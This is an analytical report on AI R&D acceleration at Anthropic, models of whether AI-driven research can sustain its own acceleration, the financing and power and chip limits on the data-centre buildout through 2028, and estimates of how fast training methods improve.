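METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If both figures are roughly right, most of the extra productivity does not lead to faster progress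 in the models. Employees may overestimate how much AI helps them, or their projects may depend on something AI does not speed up, such as compute for experiments.

Readers cannot check the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

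KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, believes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. She and the company disagree only slightly. A total speed-up of 1.9×, of which AI supplies 80%, means a speed-up of about 1.7× due to AI, so a small change in the estimate, or in how one reads the policy, determines whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

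Benchmarks are a poor basis for such a fine judgement. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI had by December proposed another measure, the perplexity of its base models, which is how badly they predict text before post-training. Perplexity doesn't depend on a choice of test problems, though it would miss gains from post-training.

The assessment changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also estimate an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7×. In August, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.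 The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Most of the forecasters' simpler methods give a date between July 2027 and mid-2028 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulations that match a 1.7× speed-up in November. The forecasts differ because they extend a recent trend at one company in different ways, so any errors METR made affect all of them. The forecasters published quickly and warn that they may have made mistakes, but they think it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions.

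### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI can double the pace of research without making it accelerate indefinitely. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the first successful office photocopier, released in 1959. It made research slightly faster permanently, including research on better photocopiers, but the feedback effect faded almost immediately. The feedback from AI would also fade if the first automated researchers built successors that performed twice as well, those successors achieved only a 1.5× improvement, and the gains kept shrinking with each generation.

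Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what it would take for the gains to keep growing. They call acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress speeds up even when the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. In their model, this happens when

r × u × c > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The return to research, r, is how much algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises. The factor u is how much research effort rises when models become more capable, and c is how much more capable models become when algorithms improve. If their product is below one, each round of improvement is proportionally smaller than the last, and growth slows unless people or compute are added from outside.

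Using data available in September, Cunningham and his co-authors calculated that for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggested a gain of about 9% a point since coding agents appeared. At 15 points a year, a 9% gain per point multiplies productivity by about 3.6 annually, while a 15% gain would multiply it by about 8. The paper therefore concludes that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration. It also finds that the gain per point has been rising, and does not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

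MacAskill and Moorhouse gave roughly even odds that such a loop would sustain itself, but their estimate concerns a time when AI has already automated the research. At that point, doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so u × c is about one and whether the loop sustains itself depends only on r. Today AI does only part of the research, so u is smaller, and the two papers can both be right.

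METR's later findings do not settle the question, because a loop below the threshold can still double the pace for a while. The staff reports are more informative. Self-reported productivity at Anthropic doubled within a few months, after employees moved from Claude Mythos 5 to a newer internal model. That is a compound gain of 15% per point if the newer model scores five points higher, or 9% if it scores eight points higher. But employees' sense that they are twice as productive is weak evidence about the productivity of research as a whole.

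Even a loop that passes the threshold might not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute to almost nothing would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, especially in work whose results are easy to check, such as speeding up the low-level programs that run on chips. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. It starts from several researchers' complaint that agents have so far taken only the low-hanging fruit.

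Better data would help more than a better model. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much inference compute laboratories use for research, or how fast that amount is growing. MacAskill and Moorhouse's 25× figure depends on this quantity, since they assume research keeps a constant share of inference compute.

AI systems might also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work. The economists call these narrow and broad capabilities, and only the narrow ones are needed to keep the loop going. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks already exaggerate what AI can do even within research. He writes that records of real work at OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons than METR's tasks suggest. OpenAI's horizon at an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026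 than METR's trend predicts. METR's doubling at Anthropic concerns well-specified tasks, so both findings could be correct. Anthropic has not published comparable records, so Naam uses little or no data from the company, and it is unclear whether its researchers would show the same gap.

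## Can the buildout keep its pace after 2027?

Companies have already paid for much of the computing capacity due in 2027. The dispute is about 2028 and later, when growth will depend on loans not yet made and on power and chips that may not arrive in time.

### Spending has overtaken cash flow

In June 2026, Epoch AI forecast that hyperscaler capex would overtake operating cash flow (the cash a business takes in from customers minus its running costs) in the third quarter. It fitted trends to three years of accounts from Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, in which capex grew about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%. Starting the fit at other dates made the predicted crossing about a quarter earlier or later.

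The five firms' capex overtook their cash flow on schedule. In the third quarter they spent $230 billion and took in $199 billion, according to Binance Research figures in CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI*. For the first nine months of the year, *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) gives $556.9 billion of capex against $542.9 billion of cash flow, the first such shortfall in data going back to 2011. Subtracting the third quarter leaves a surplus of about $17 billion for the first half, so the shortfall is recent.

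Free cash flow turned negative at Alphabet and Meta well before their own trends implied. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, reports that Alphabet's turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, when Epoch AI had projected early 2027, and that Meta's did so a year before the projected third quarter of 2027. A European fine and the cost of stocking TPU systems for sale added to Alphabet's third-quarter deficit of $9.1 billion. Microsoft still covered its $39.4 billion of capex from $58 billion of cash flow, but it expects to spend over $50 billion in the following quarter.

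Further growth now depends on outside investors, though none of these firms is close to running out of money. All five make a profit, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of a server over its useful life, and Meta alone has more than $82 billion in cash and securities. But the five firms have already cut their share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion. This saved $68 billion, and further cuts would save little more. Alphabet raised about $12 billion from share sales and $29 billion from debt. In October Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first dollar bonds since 2017.

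By a rough calculation, if capex reaches $1.2 trillion in 2027, the five firms will need about $290 billion of outside money that year, before paying any dividends. This assumes that fourth-quarter cash flow matches the third quarter's, bringing the 2026 total to about $740 billion, and that cash flow then grows 23% a year, to $910 billion in 2027 and $1.12 trillion in 2028. If capex grew another 70% in 2028, the firms would need about $920 billion of outside money that year, compared with $280 billion if capex grew only to $1.4 trillion.

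Cash flow may also grow more slowly than that. The four firms other than Oracle increased their cash flow by only 10.4% in the year to the third quarter, while their capex rose 108%, according to 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026). If all five firms' cash flow grew 10%, their shortfall in 2027 would be nearly $400 billion.

### Who lends, sells and guarantees

JPMorgan expects companies to sell $450 billion of investment-grade bonds for AI in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau*. The bank thinks debt markets are approaching their limits at that scale. Banks earn fees from arranging bond sales, so they have little reason to exaggerate the strain.

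So far, borrowing costs have risen little for strong borrowers. After investors bought about $75 billion of additional bonds in June and July 2026, the extra interest they demanded from some hyperscalers rose by about 0.15 percentage points, and part of the increase later reversed, according to 金融界's *小摩：AI资本开支持续扩张 科技企业今年发债规模或达5400亿美元* (2026). On $290 billion of new debt, 0.15 points would cost $435 million a year, which is trivial for these firms. Oracle is in a weaker position. The rating agency S&P downgraded it, and investors now demand almost as much extra interest from it as from companies with junk ratings.

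AI laboratories can borrow on this scale only with help from their suppliers. Epoch AI traced how this works for Anthropic.

1. Funds managed by Apollo, along with Blackstone and several banks, committed $34.5 billion of loans to a company created for the deal.
2. That company buys more than one gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go towards the loans.
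3. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits from sales of TPU systems, covers most of any loss on $30 billion of the debt.
4. Separate developers borrowed $15.2 billion to build five data centres. They will rent them to the cloud firm Fluidstack, which will provide the space to Anthropic.
5. If Fluidstack stops paying rent, Google covers part of the loss.

Most of the debt that Broadcom guarantees pays 5.75% interest. Investors were willing to rely on Anthropic without a guarantee for only $4.5 billion of debt, which pays 8.5%, partly because its holders are last in line for repayment. The guarantees also concentrate risk, because Broadcom could lose sales and owe the lenders money at the same time if demand for AI fell sharply.

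Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by the end of 2028. At the first deal's price per gigawatt, the chips alone would cost nearly $700 billion. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. This is convincing for 2027, but it is based on a deal less than a tenth the size of the plan for 2028.

Whether lenders keep funding the buildout will depend on how much customers pay for AI. Goldman Sachs estimates that the hyperscalers need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue over the next five years to break even, according to 聯合新聞網's *高盛預測 雲端大咖將放緩AI支出*. For strong returns, users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications, according to Al Bayan. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026 and OpenAI's had passed $40 billion by August, but only part of that goes to cloud firms. The hyperscalers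 have other AI customers too, but their AI revenue would still have to grow a lot for them to break even.

Demand for computing power still exceeded supply in late 2026. Thoelcke (2026) reports in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* that CoreWeave had sold most of its capacity through 2027 and that prices for its older Nvidia chips rose 30% to 50% in one quarter. Oracle renewed expiring contracts at a 20% premium. Both companies benefit if computing power seems scarce, but customers would be unlikely to pay more for old chips if they could easily get new ones.

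### What the banks expect, and how often they have been wrong

Most forecasters expect spending to grow quickly in 2027 and much more slowly in 2028. The forecasts in the table do not all cover the same firms. Goldman Sachs has a separate estimate for the whole American economy, which CNA reports in *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027*. The Capital Economics figure comes from 文 (2026), *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近*.

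| Forecaster | What it covers | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | five hyperscalers | $800 billion, up about 100% | $1.2 trillion, up 54% | $1.4 trillion, up 12% |
| JPMorgan | AI-related capital spending | just over half the 2027 figure | $1.4 trillion | roughly level |
| Goldman Sachs | US spending on AI hardware and intellectual property, annualised at year end | over $900 billion | $1.4 trillion | not given |
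| Entext | hyperscalers | not given | up about 25% | not given |
| Capital Economics | AI investment | not given | not given | down about 10% |

JPMorgan's strategists expect that in one quarter of late 2027 or early 2028, companies will plan almost no increase in spending for the following quarter. They also forecast total spending of $7 trillion from 2027 through 2031. After $1.4 trillion in 2027, that leaves $5.6 trillion for the next four years, or an average of $1.4 trillion a year, which implies a long plateau rather than a brief pause.

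Some buyers are already more cautious. According to 文, Alibaba has said it may lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres, and Tencent is weighing how efficiently it would use AI investment in 2028. American firms sounded more confident in October. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon expects to spend meaningfully more in 2027 and Google expects a significant increase. Meta gave no figure for 2027, and its shares fell 7%.

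Analysts have repeatedly underestimated this spending. In an analysis of more than a decade of forecasts, published by Mint, Barron's found that analysts had raised their estimates of 2027 capex for the five hyperscalers by an average of 183% since first making them. The typical revision over the past decade was 33%. The estimate for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion, and the smallest increase, for Microsoft, was 78%.

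Analysts' forecasts for 2027 also once showed a sharp slowdown, as their forecasts for 2028 do now. In June 2026, they expected hyperscaler capex to grow 84% in 2026 but only 22% in 2027, to $920 billion, according to 龙 in *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*. Within months, they had raised the 2027 figure to $1.1 trillion. Analysts seem to expect a sharp slowdown in the first year beyond the companies' published plans.

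If current forecasts underestimate 2028 by the usual 33%, the hyperscalers would spend about $1.9 trillion that year, 55% more than Goldman Sachs expects for 2027. But most of the earlier revisions came when these firms could pay for the increase themselves. Under the cash-flow assumptions above, spending $1.9 trillion would require about $740 billion in outside funding, two and a half times the amount for 2027. Given the past underestimates, a forecast of 12% growth is probably too low, but another year of growth above 50% would require lenders and shareholders to provide far more money.

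### Power and construction

Delivery delays, as well as money, can limit the buildout. In October, Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity to it.

The investment research firm Bernstein considers power, not capital, the main obstacle to new sites. According to Asianet Newsable, Bernstein estimates that 35% to 40% of the capacity announced worldwide is at risk of delay or cancellation. A new site in Northern Virginia, Frankfurt or London may wait three to four years for a grid connection. High-voltage transformers and switchgear take 80 to 100 weeks to arrive, and building costs per megawatt have risen 20% to 25% since 2023. Bernstein expects cancellations to increase into 2027 and the backlog to clear after that, as new power supplies come online and cooling designs become more standard.

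SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on data centres, expects a much faster expansion. Its post *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts more than 50 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027, about as much as the world had built by the end of 2024. Brad Gerstner, an investor at Altimeter, had guessed 25 gigawatts. The firm replies that 40 campuses well into construction will alone deliver over 24 gigawatts that year. Most are more than half finished, with cooling and electrical equipment already installed outside. Hundreds of other sites are also well advanced.

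Bernstein starts from announced projects, some of which may never have had land or a power contract, while SemiAnalysis tracks buildings as they go up and says it has already allowed for delays. If Bernstein's estimate of the share at risk applied to the 60 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis counts as under construction, 36 to 39 gigawatts would still arrive on time. The share at risk should be smaller at sites where the equipment is already in place.

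Gerstner's figure of 25 gigawatts therefore looks too low, unless many nearly finished sites fail to get power. The evidence for the other half of the SemiAnalysis forecast is harder to assess, because much of it is available only to subscribers. The firm does report just under $1 trillion of binding data-centre leases signed in 2026.

The forecast of 50 gigawatts is also hard to reconcile with the banks' figures. A gigawatt usually costs about $38 billion, so 50 gigawatts would cost $1.9 trillion, and the $1.4 trillion that JPMorgan forecasts would pay for only about 37. Part of the gap exists because companies paid for some of the 2027 capacity in earlier years. The rest means that either spending will exceed the bank's forecast or some buildings will stand partly empty.

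### Chips and memory

Data centres could stand empty because their owners can't get chips. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues suggest that memory chips and logic chips (the processors that do the calculations) may replace data centres and power as the main shortage in 2027 and 2028. Goldman Sachs also lists memory among the likely constraints, along with electricity, labour and the pace of construction.

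A chip shortage could last longer than a power shortage. Developers can sometimes avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating electricity on site, but advanced memory and processors require specialised factories. New factories have lead times of four to five years, so those started in 2027 would add no supply before 2031, although upgrading existing ones is quicker.

A shortage would also raise prices, so the same spending would buy less compute. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had already risen about 30% that year. If the price of buying chips also rose, forecasts that assume compute gets cheaper every year would be too optimistic, even if spending grew as expected.

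### Public opposition and deliberate slowdowns

*Goldman Sachs sieht KI-Investitionstempo 2027 am Gipfel* reports that technology shares fell after Democratic victories in the American midterm elections of November 2026 raised fears of tighter rules on data centres. Goldman Sachs thinks the result poses only a limited risk to AI investment. SemiAnalysis argues that moratoriums, which temporarily halt government approval of data centres, have less effect than people think. Both may be right about 2027, since a ban on new permits doesn't usually stop a building that is nearly finished. But because construction takes one to three years, a widespread moratorium in 2027 would mostly reduce the capacity opening between 2028 and 2030, and none of the forecasts in the table gives a figure for that reduction.

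Developers may also choose to slow down for safety reasons. Fitzgerald thinks Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027 unless there is serious "pacing" of the AI market.

A short pause in training would have little effect on spending. A laboratory that stops a training run still has to pay for its chips and can use them to serve customers. Anthropic's lease on its TPU systems lasts five years, and Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its capex for 2026. A pause long enough to delay several generations of models would have a larger effect, because it would reduce the revenue that lenders are counting on.

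### Why flat spending still adds chips

If annual spending on chips levels off, companies will still add to their stock of chips each year, and each dollar will buy about 30% more compute than it did a year earlier. But as the stock grows, each year's purchases will make up a smaller proportion of it.

The next table shows this calculation, which starts with the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 13.5 million of them in that year. Spending follows Goldman Sachs's forecast in 2026 and 2027 and then stays flat, as JPMorgan expects. The calculation assumes that spending on chips grows in line with hyperscaler capex, that companies receive chips in the year they pay for them, and that nobody retires any.

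| Year | Growth in spending | Chips added, millions of H100-equivalents | Stock at year end, millions | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100% | 35 | 55 | 2.7× |
| 2027 | 54% | 70 | 126 | 2.3× |
| 2028 | 0% | 91 | 217 | 1.7× |
| 2029 | 0% | 119 | 336 | 1.5× |
| 2030 | 0% | 154 | 490 | 1.5× |

In this scenario, the world adds more compute in 2028 than in any earlier year, but growth in the total stock falls from 2.3× to 1.7×. If spending stayed flat for many years, growth would approach 1.3×, the rate at which chips improve. Retiring old chips would make little difference before 2033 if chips last six years, as Alphabet assumes its servers do.

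With a plateau from 2028, the stock still reaches 490 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030. Epoch AI projected 600 million for that year in its forecast that scaling would continue. The plateau would therefore leave the world with only about a fifth less compute than the optimistic forecast requires, because so much of the growth comes before 2028. The effect would be larger after 2030, because the stock would be growing much more slowly by then.

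The slowdown could also begin earlier if power runs short. OpenAI had about 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the end of 2025. If that figure grows 1.4× a year, as computing per watt has at the largest sites, the chips added in 2027 would need about 40 gigawatts. With only 25 gigawatts of new capacity, companies could switch on about 44 million of the 70 million H100-equivalents, and the stock of working chips would grow about 1.8× that year instead of 2.3×.

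To keep chip sales growing 2.5× a year, the rate since 2024, buyers would have to increase spending by about 92% a year. Starting from $1.2 trillion in 2027, they would spend $2.3 trillion in 2028 and $4.4 trillion in 2029.

### How long the laboratories could outgrow everyone else

When the world's stock slows, the leading laboratories can still outbid other users for a while, but they can use this reserve only once. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had roughly 25% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so taking all of it would give them four times as much. At 3.3× a year, a group of laboratories would use up that gain in about fourteen months:

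ln 4 / ln 3.3 = 1.16 years

That figure leaves out growth in the stock itself. If the stock also grows, the laboratories need to take fewer chips from others each year, so the reserve lasts longer. The time until they hold everything is

T = ln(1/s) / ln(g/w)

where s is their share at the start, g the yearly growth of their compute and w the yearly growth of the world's stock.

| Growth of the world's stock, per year | Time for laboratories growing 3.3× a year to go from 25% to 100% |
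|---|---|
| none | 14 months |
| 1.5× | 21 months |
| 2× | 2.8 years |
| 2.5× | 5 years |

The reserve therefore runs out fastest when spending stops growing, which is when developers need it most. If the laboratories still held 25% of the stock at the end of 2027, spending then went flat, and their compute kept growing 3.3× a year, they would hold 48% of the stock at the end of 2028 and all of it shortly before the end of 2029. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the stock, at about 1.5× a year.

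In practice the laboratories would have to slow down sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry, so the laboratories' share of chips is likely to be above 25% by the end of 2027. They will also never hold all the chips, because other firms will keep some for their own uses. If their share could reach at most 60%, the gain from 25% would be 2.4×, or about nine months of growth at 3.3× a year.

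Giving the largest training run a larger share of a laboratory's compute would prolong growth only briefly. Raising the share from a tenth to a half would make the run five times larger, equal to one year of growth at the 5× rate. Combined with the fourfold gain from taking over the world's chips, this would provide less than two years of growth at that rate.

Epoch AI draws a similar conclusion. Once the top developers have absorbed the spare compute, they could keep quadrupling their own compute every year only if capex more than doubled annually. Capex would already be about $1 trillion in 2027, so it could grow that fast only if AI had started to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

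### What to look for in 2027 and 2028

The hyperscalers' spending plans for 2027 will be the earliest evidence. In January 2026 the four largest spenders were planning to spend at least $640 billion that year, and by October they had raised that to between $720 billion and $740 billion. Another increase of that size during 2027 would suggest that analysts are underestimating 2028 too. If the firms instead cut their plans and blamed late buildings, that would point to a delay, but if they blamed expensive debt, it would suggest that they had reached the limit of what they could finance.

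By the end of 2027, satellite images and company reports should show how much new capacity is running. A total near 50 gigawatts would support SemiAnalysis's forecast, while one near 25 would mean that power or construction had slowed growth before finance did. The total must include only capacity with working chips, since data centers without them can't train models.

The flat quarter that JPMorgan forecasts should come in late 2027 or early 2028. One flat quarter would be weak evidence of a slowdown, because customers sometimes wait for a new generation of chips. A full year of spending close to the 2027 level would be much stronger evidence. Spending growth of 50% or more in 2028 would refute the forecasts of a plateau, although chip sales would then still grow only about 2× a year.

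Chip rental prices would help explain a plateau in spending. If rents for old chips kept rising while spending flattened, customers would still want more compute, and growth could resume once suppliers caught up. If rents fell instead, customers would have as much compute as they were willing to pay for, and lenders would have good reason to stop lending.

In 2028, the laboratories' compute growth could be a misleading guide to the pace of the wider buildout. If OpenAI and Anthropic triple their compute that year while world chip sales grow only 1.3×, their models may keep improving at the usual pace. But the two companies will be doing this by taking a larger share of the world's compute, and they could run out of room to increase that share by 2029.

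## Does progress in methods come from researchers or from compute?

If chips run short after 2027, laboratories can try to compensate with more researchers, or with AI systems that do researchers' work. How much this would help depends on whether better methods come mainly from researchers or from compute. Both matter, but people disagree about how much progress one can produce when the other stops growing.

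### How fast methods have improved

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that methods improved about 3× a year, but their estimate covers only pre-training, in models published up to 2023. Estimates from late 2025 use newer models and include some of the gains from post-training, and most of them are higher.

In their later paper on benchmarks, Ho and colleagues assume that a model's capability score equals k log F + b, where F is its training compute and b the quality of its methods. They first estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, and the average was 0.168. Models within a family share the same methods, so differences in their scores must come from compute. With that value of k, b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the compute needed to reach a given score fell about 6× a year. This estimate depends heavily on k, because a smaller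 k means that more of the gain came from methods. The Llama 3.1 family alone implies 20× a year, while Llama 2 implies 4×.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a simpler approach. For each capability level, it takes the models that reached that level with the least compute so far, draws a line through them and measures how steeply the line falls. Depending on how the lines are averaged, the estimated compute needed to reach a given level falls by 16× or 60× a year.

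Trend lines fitted to only a few models can be badly wrong. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Repeating that gain every month for a year would multiply efficiency by 5^12, or more than 200 million. Statistical models have problems too. The 2024 estimate assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

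| Estimate | Method | Fall in compute needed, per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | statistical model, pre-training only | 3× | 1.5× to 64×, with updated data |
| Whitfill and colleagues | time horizons compared with training compute | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× |
| Ho and colleagues, benchmarks paper | capability scores compared with training compute | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI | lines through the most efficient models | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200×, around a forecast of 20× |
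| Epoch AI | judgement from the other estimates | 10× | 2× to 50× |

MIRI's figure measures catch-up, the speed at which developers learn to match an existing model more cheaply. They can do this partly by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. This method saves followers a great deal of money, but it doesn't show how to build a model better than the larger one. A forecast of the most capable models should therefore rely more on the lower estimates, though even these may be several times too high or too low.

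### Gains that appear only at scale

All these estimates treat better methods as separate from compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with old and new methods. They changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the model records word order, and measured how much compute it took to reach the same loss. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. Several overlapped, so the changes together saved only 7.9×, whereas multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7×.

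Those savings are tiny compared with the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. The researchers looked for the rest by training Transformers and LSTMs, the older type of network that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one.

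Extending the two curves to 2023 levels of compute gives a 352× gain from the switch to early Transformers. Hoffmann and colleagues' better balance between model size and data contributes a further 3.7×, and everything else the researchers counted contributes about 2.6×. Multiplied together, these gains come to roughly 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the total comes from the first two changes, and the gain from each depends on how much compute a developer uses.

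A developer who kept the same Transformer design and enlarged it every year would appear to make rapid progress in methods. Its efficiency would rise 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer of the same size. If compute grows 4.1× a year, as the paper assumes, then the advantage over LSTMs grows about 2.2× with each tenfold increase in compute. A laboratory that stopped enlarging its training runs would stop getting this part of the yearly gain, no matter how good its researchers were.

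Researchers invented the Transformer, and the extra compute would have produced much less progress without it, so the remaining 12% is not the whole of their contribution. The experiments show that a few ideas accounted for most of the gain and that these ideas became more valuable as developers added compute, but they don't provide a way to divide the credit between researchers and compute.

The extrapolation is also very long. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and reaching 2023 levels of compute means extending the curves by about four orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two changes still account for most of the gain if the difference in slope is 25% larger or smaller, but they did not test new data sets.

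Epoch AI suspects that better data explains much of the progress. Developers have replaced raw web text with filtered and synthetic data aimed at the tasks they care about, and capabilities improved over about a year in which training compute grew little, which scale can't easily explain. But Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web data sets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, so data may not explain all of the progress either. How much of it came from data affects the value of researchers, because people can improve data without a larger training run, although they need compute to generate synthetic text and test the results.

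### Adding researchers to the equation

The forecast of a compute slowdown used an equation in which only experiments improve methods. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers. Methods then improve, in the long run, at the rate

g_A = (λ/β)[(1 − α)g_E + αg_L]

where g_A, g_E and g_L are the logarithmic growth rates of methods, experiment compute and research labour. The weight α, between zero and one, sets how much labour matters compared with compute. The ratio λ/β sets how much better methods become when both inputs grow.

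Suppose λ/β is 1, α is 0.5, experiment compute grows 3.3× a year and staff grow 1.2×. The logarithmic growth rates are 1.19 for compute and 0.18 for staff. Half of each is 0.60 and 0.09, for a total of 0.69. Methods therefore improve about 2× a year, and compute accounts for about 87% of the growth.

| Weight on labour, α | Improvement in methods, per year | Share of the growth from compute |
|---|---|---|
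| 0 | 3.3× | 100% |
| 0.2 | 2.7× | 96% |
| 0.33 | 2.4× | 93% |
| 0.5 | 2.0× | 87% |
| 0.8 | 1.5× | 62% |
| 1 | 1.2× | 0% |

Compute supplies more than half the growth unless α is above 0.87, mostly because staff numbers grow so slowly in the example. At α = 0.5, a 1% increase in staff helps exactly as much as a 1% increase in compute, and if staff doubled every year, compute's share would fall to 63%. So a large share for compute in past growth doesn't show that hiring is ineffective.

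A one-time increase in staff leaves a laboratory with lastingly better methods, but it speeds up their improvement only temporarily. In the same example, doubling the staff once, on top of its usual growth, eventually makes methods about 1.4 times better than they would have been, which equals about six months of progress. To keep methods improving faster, the laboratory would have to keep its staff growing faster than usual.

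The weight α is hard to measure, so economists infer it from budgets. If firms divide their money efficiently and markets are competitive, labour's weight equals its share of research spending. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate that compute makes up 59% to 75% of OpenAI's research spending and use 67%, which leaves labour a weight of 0.33. Each year from 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7×, its staff grew about 2.3×, and methods in the field improved about 3×. These figures imply that λ/β is about 0.95 and that compute supplied about 76% of the growth in OpenAI's research inputs.

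Whitfill and colleagues borrow the 0.67 but use it as the weight on labour instead of compute. The swap makes little difference to their conclusion. They report that halving compute's growth rate would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45%. With compute growing 3.3× a year and staff 1.6×, the slowdown would be about 42% under their weights and 47% under the corrected ones.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, give almost the opposite weights, 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for compute. They also use budgets, but those of American research and development organisations in general, which spend about 80% of the value they produce on staff. These weights explain why AI papers and patents have doubled only every ten years while computing power doubled every two. The weights fit benchmark results less well, because those results have doubled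 about every three years or faster. A labour weight of 0.8 may be reasonable for the long history of the whole field, but 0.33 is probably the better starting point for a frontier laboratory, which spends its money very differently.

On these estimates for OpenAI, a slowdown in compute would be hard to offset. If its experiment compute grew only 2× a year, OpenAI would have to increase research labour about 8× a year to keep methods improving 3×. No company can hire that fast, but AI systems might supply that much labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure for the growth of AI research effort, corrected for running costs, is also 8×.

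Under these weights, progress from AI labour would still not accelerate on its own without more compute. When compute stays fixed, only labour's third of the return remains, so λ/β falls from 0.95 to about 0.3, well below the threshold of 1 for such acceleration. If methods improve 10× a year instead of 3×, the same calculation gives about 0.7. It reaches 1 only if methods improve more than about 30× a year, and the higher of MIRI's central estimates is the only one above that rate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites higher estimates of λ/β, from 1.2 to 1.9, for three areas of AI research. These count published papers as the input, and a third of each is still below 1.

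### Why steady progress needs growing effort

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, measures research productivity in various fields by dividing the rate of improvement by the number of researchers. It counts researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. In the best-known case, computer chips, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity has halved about every 13 years.

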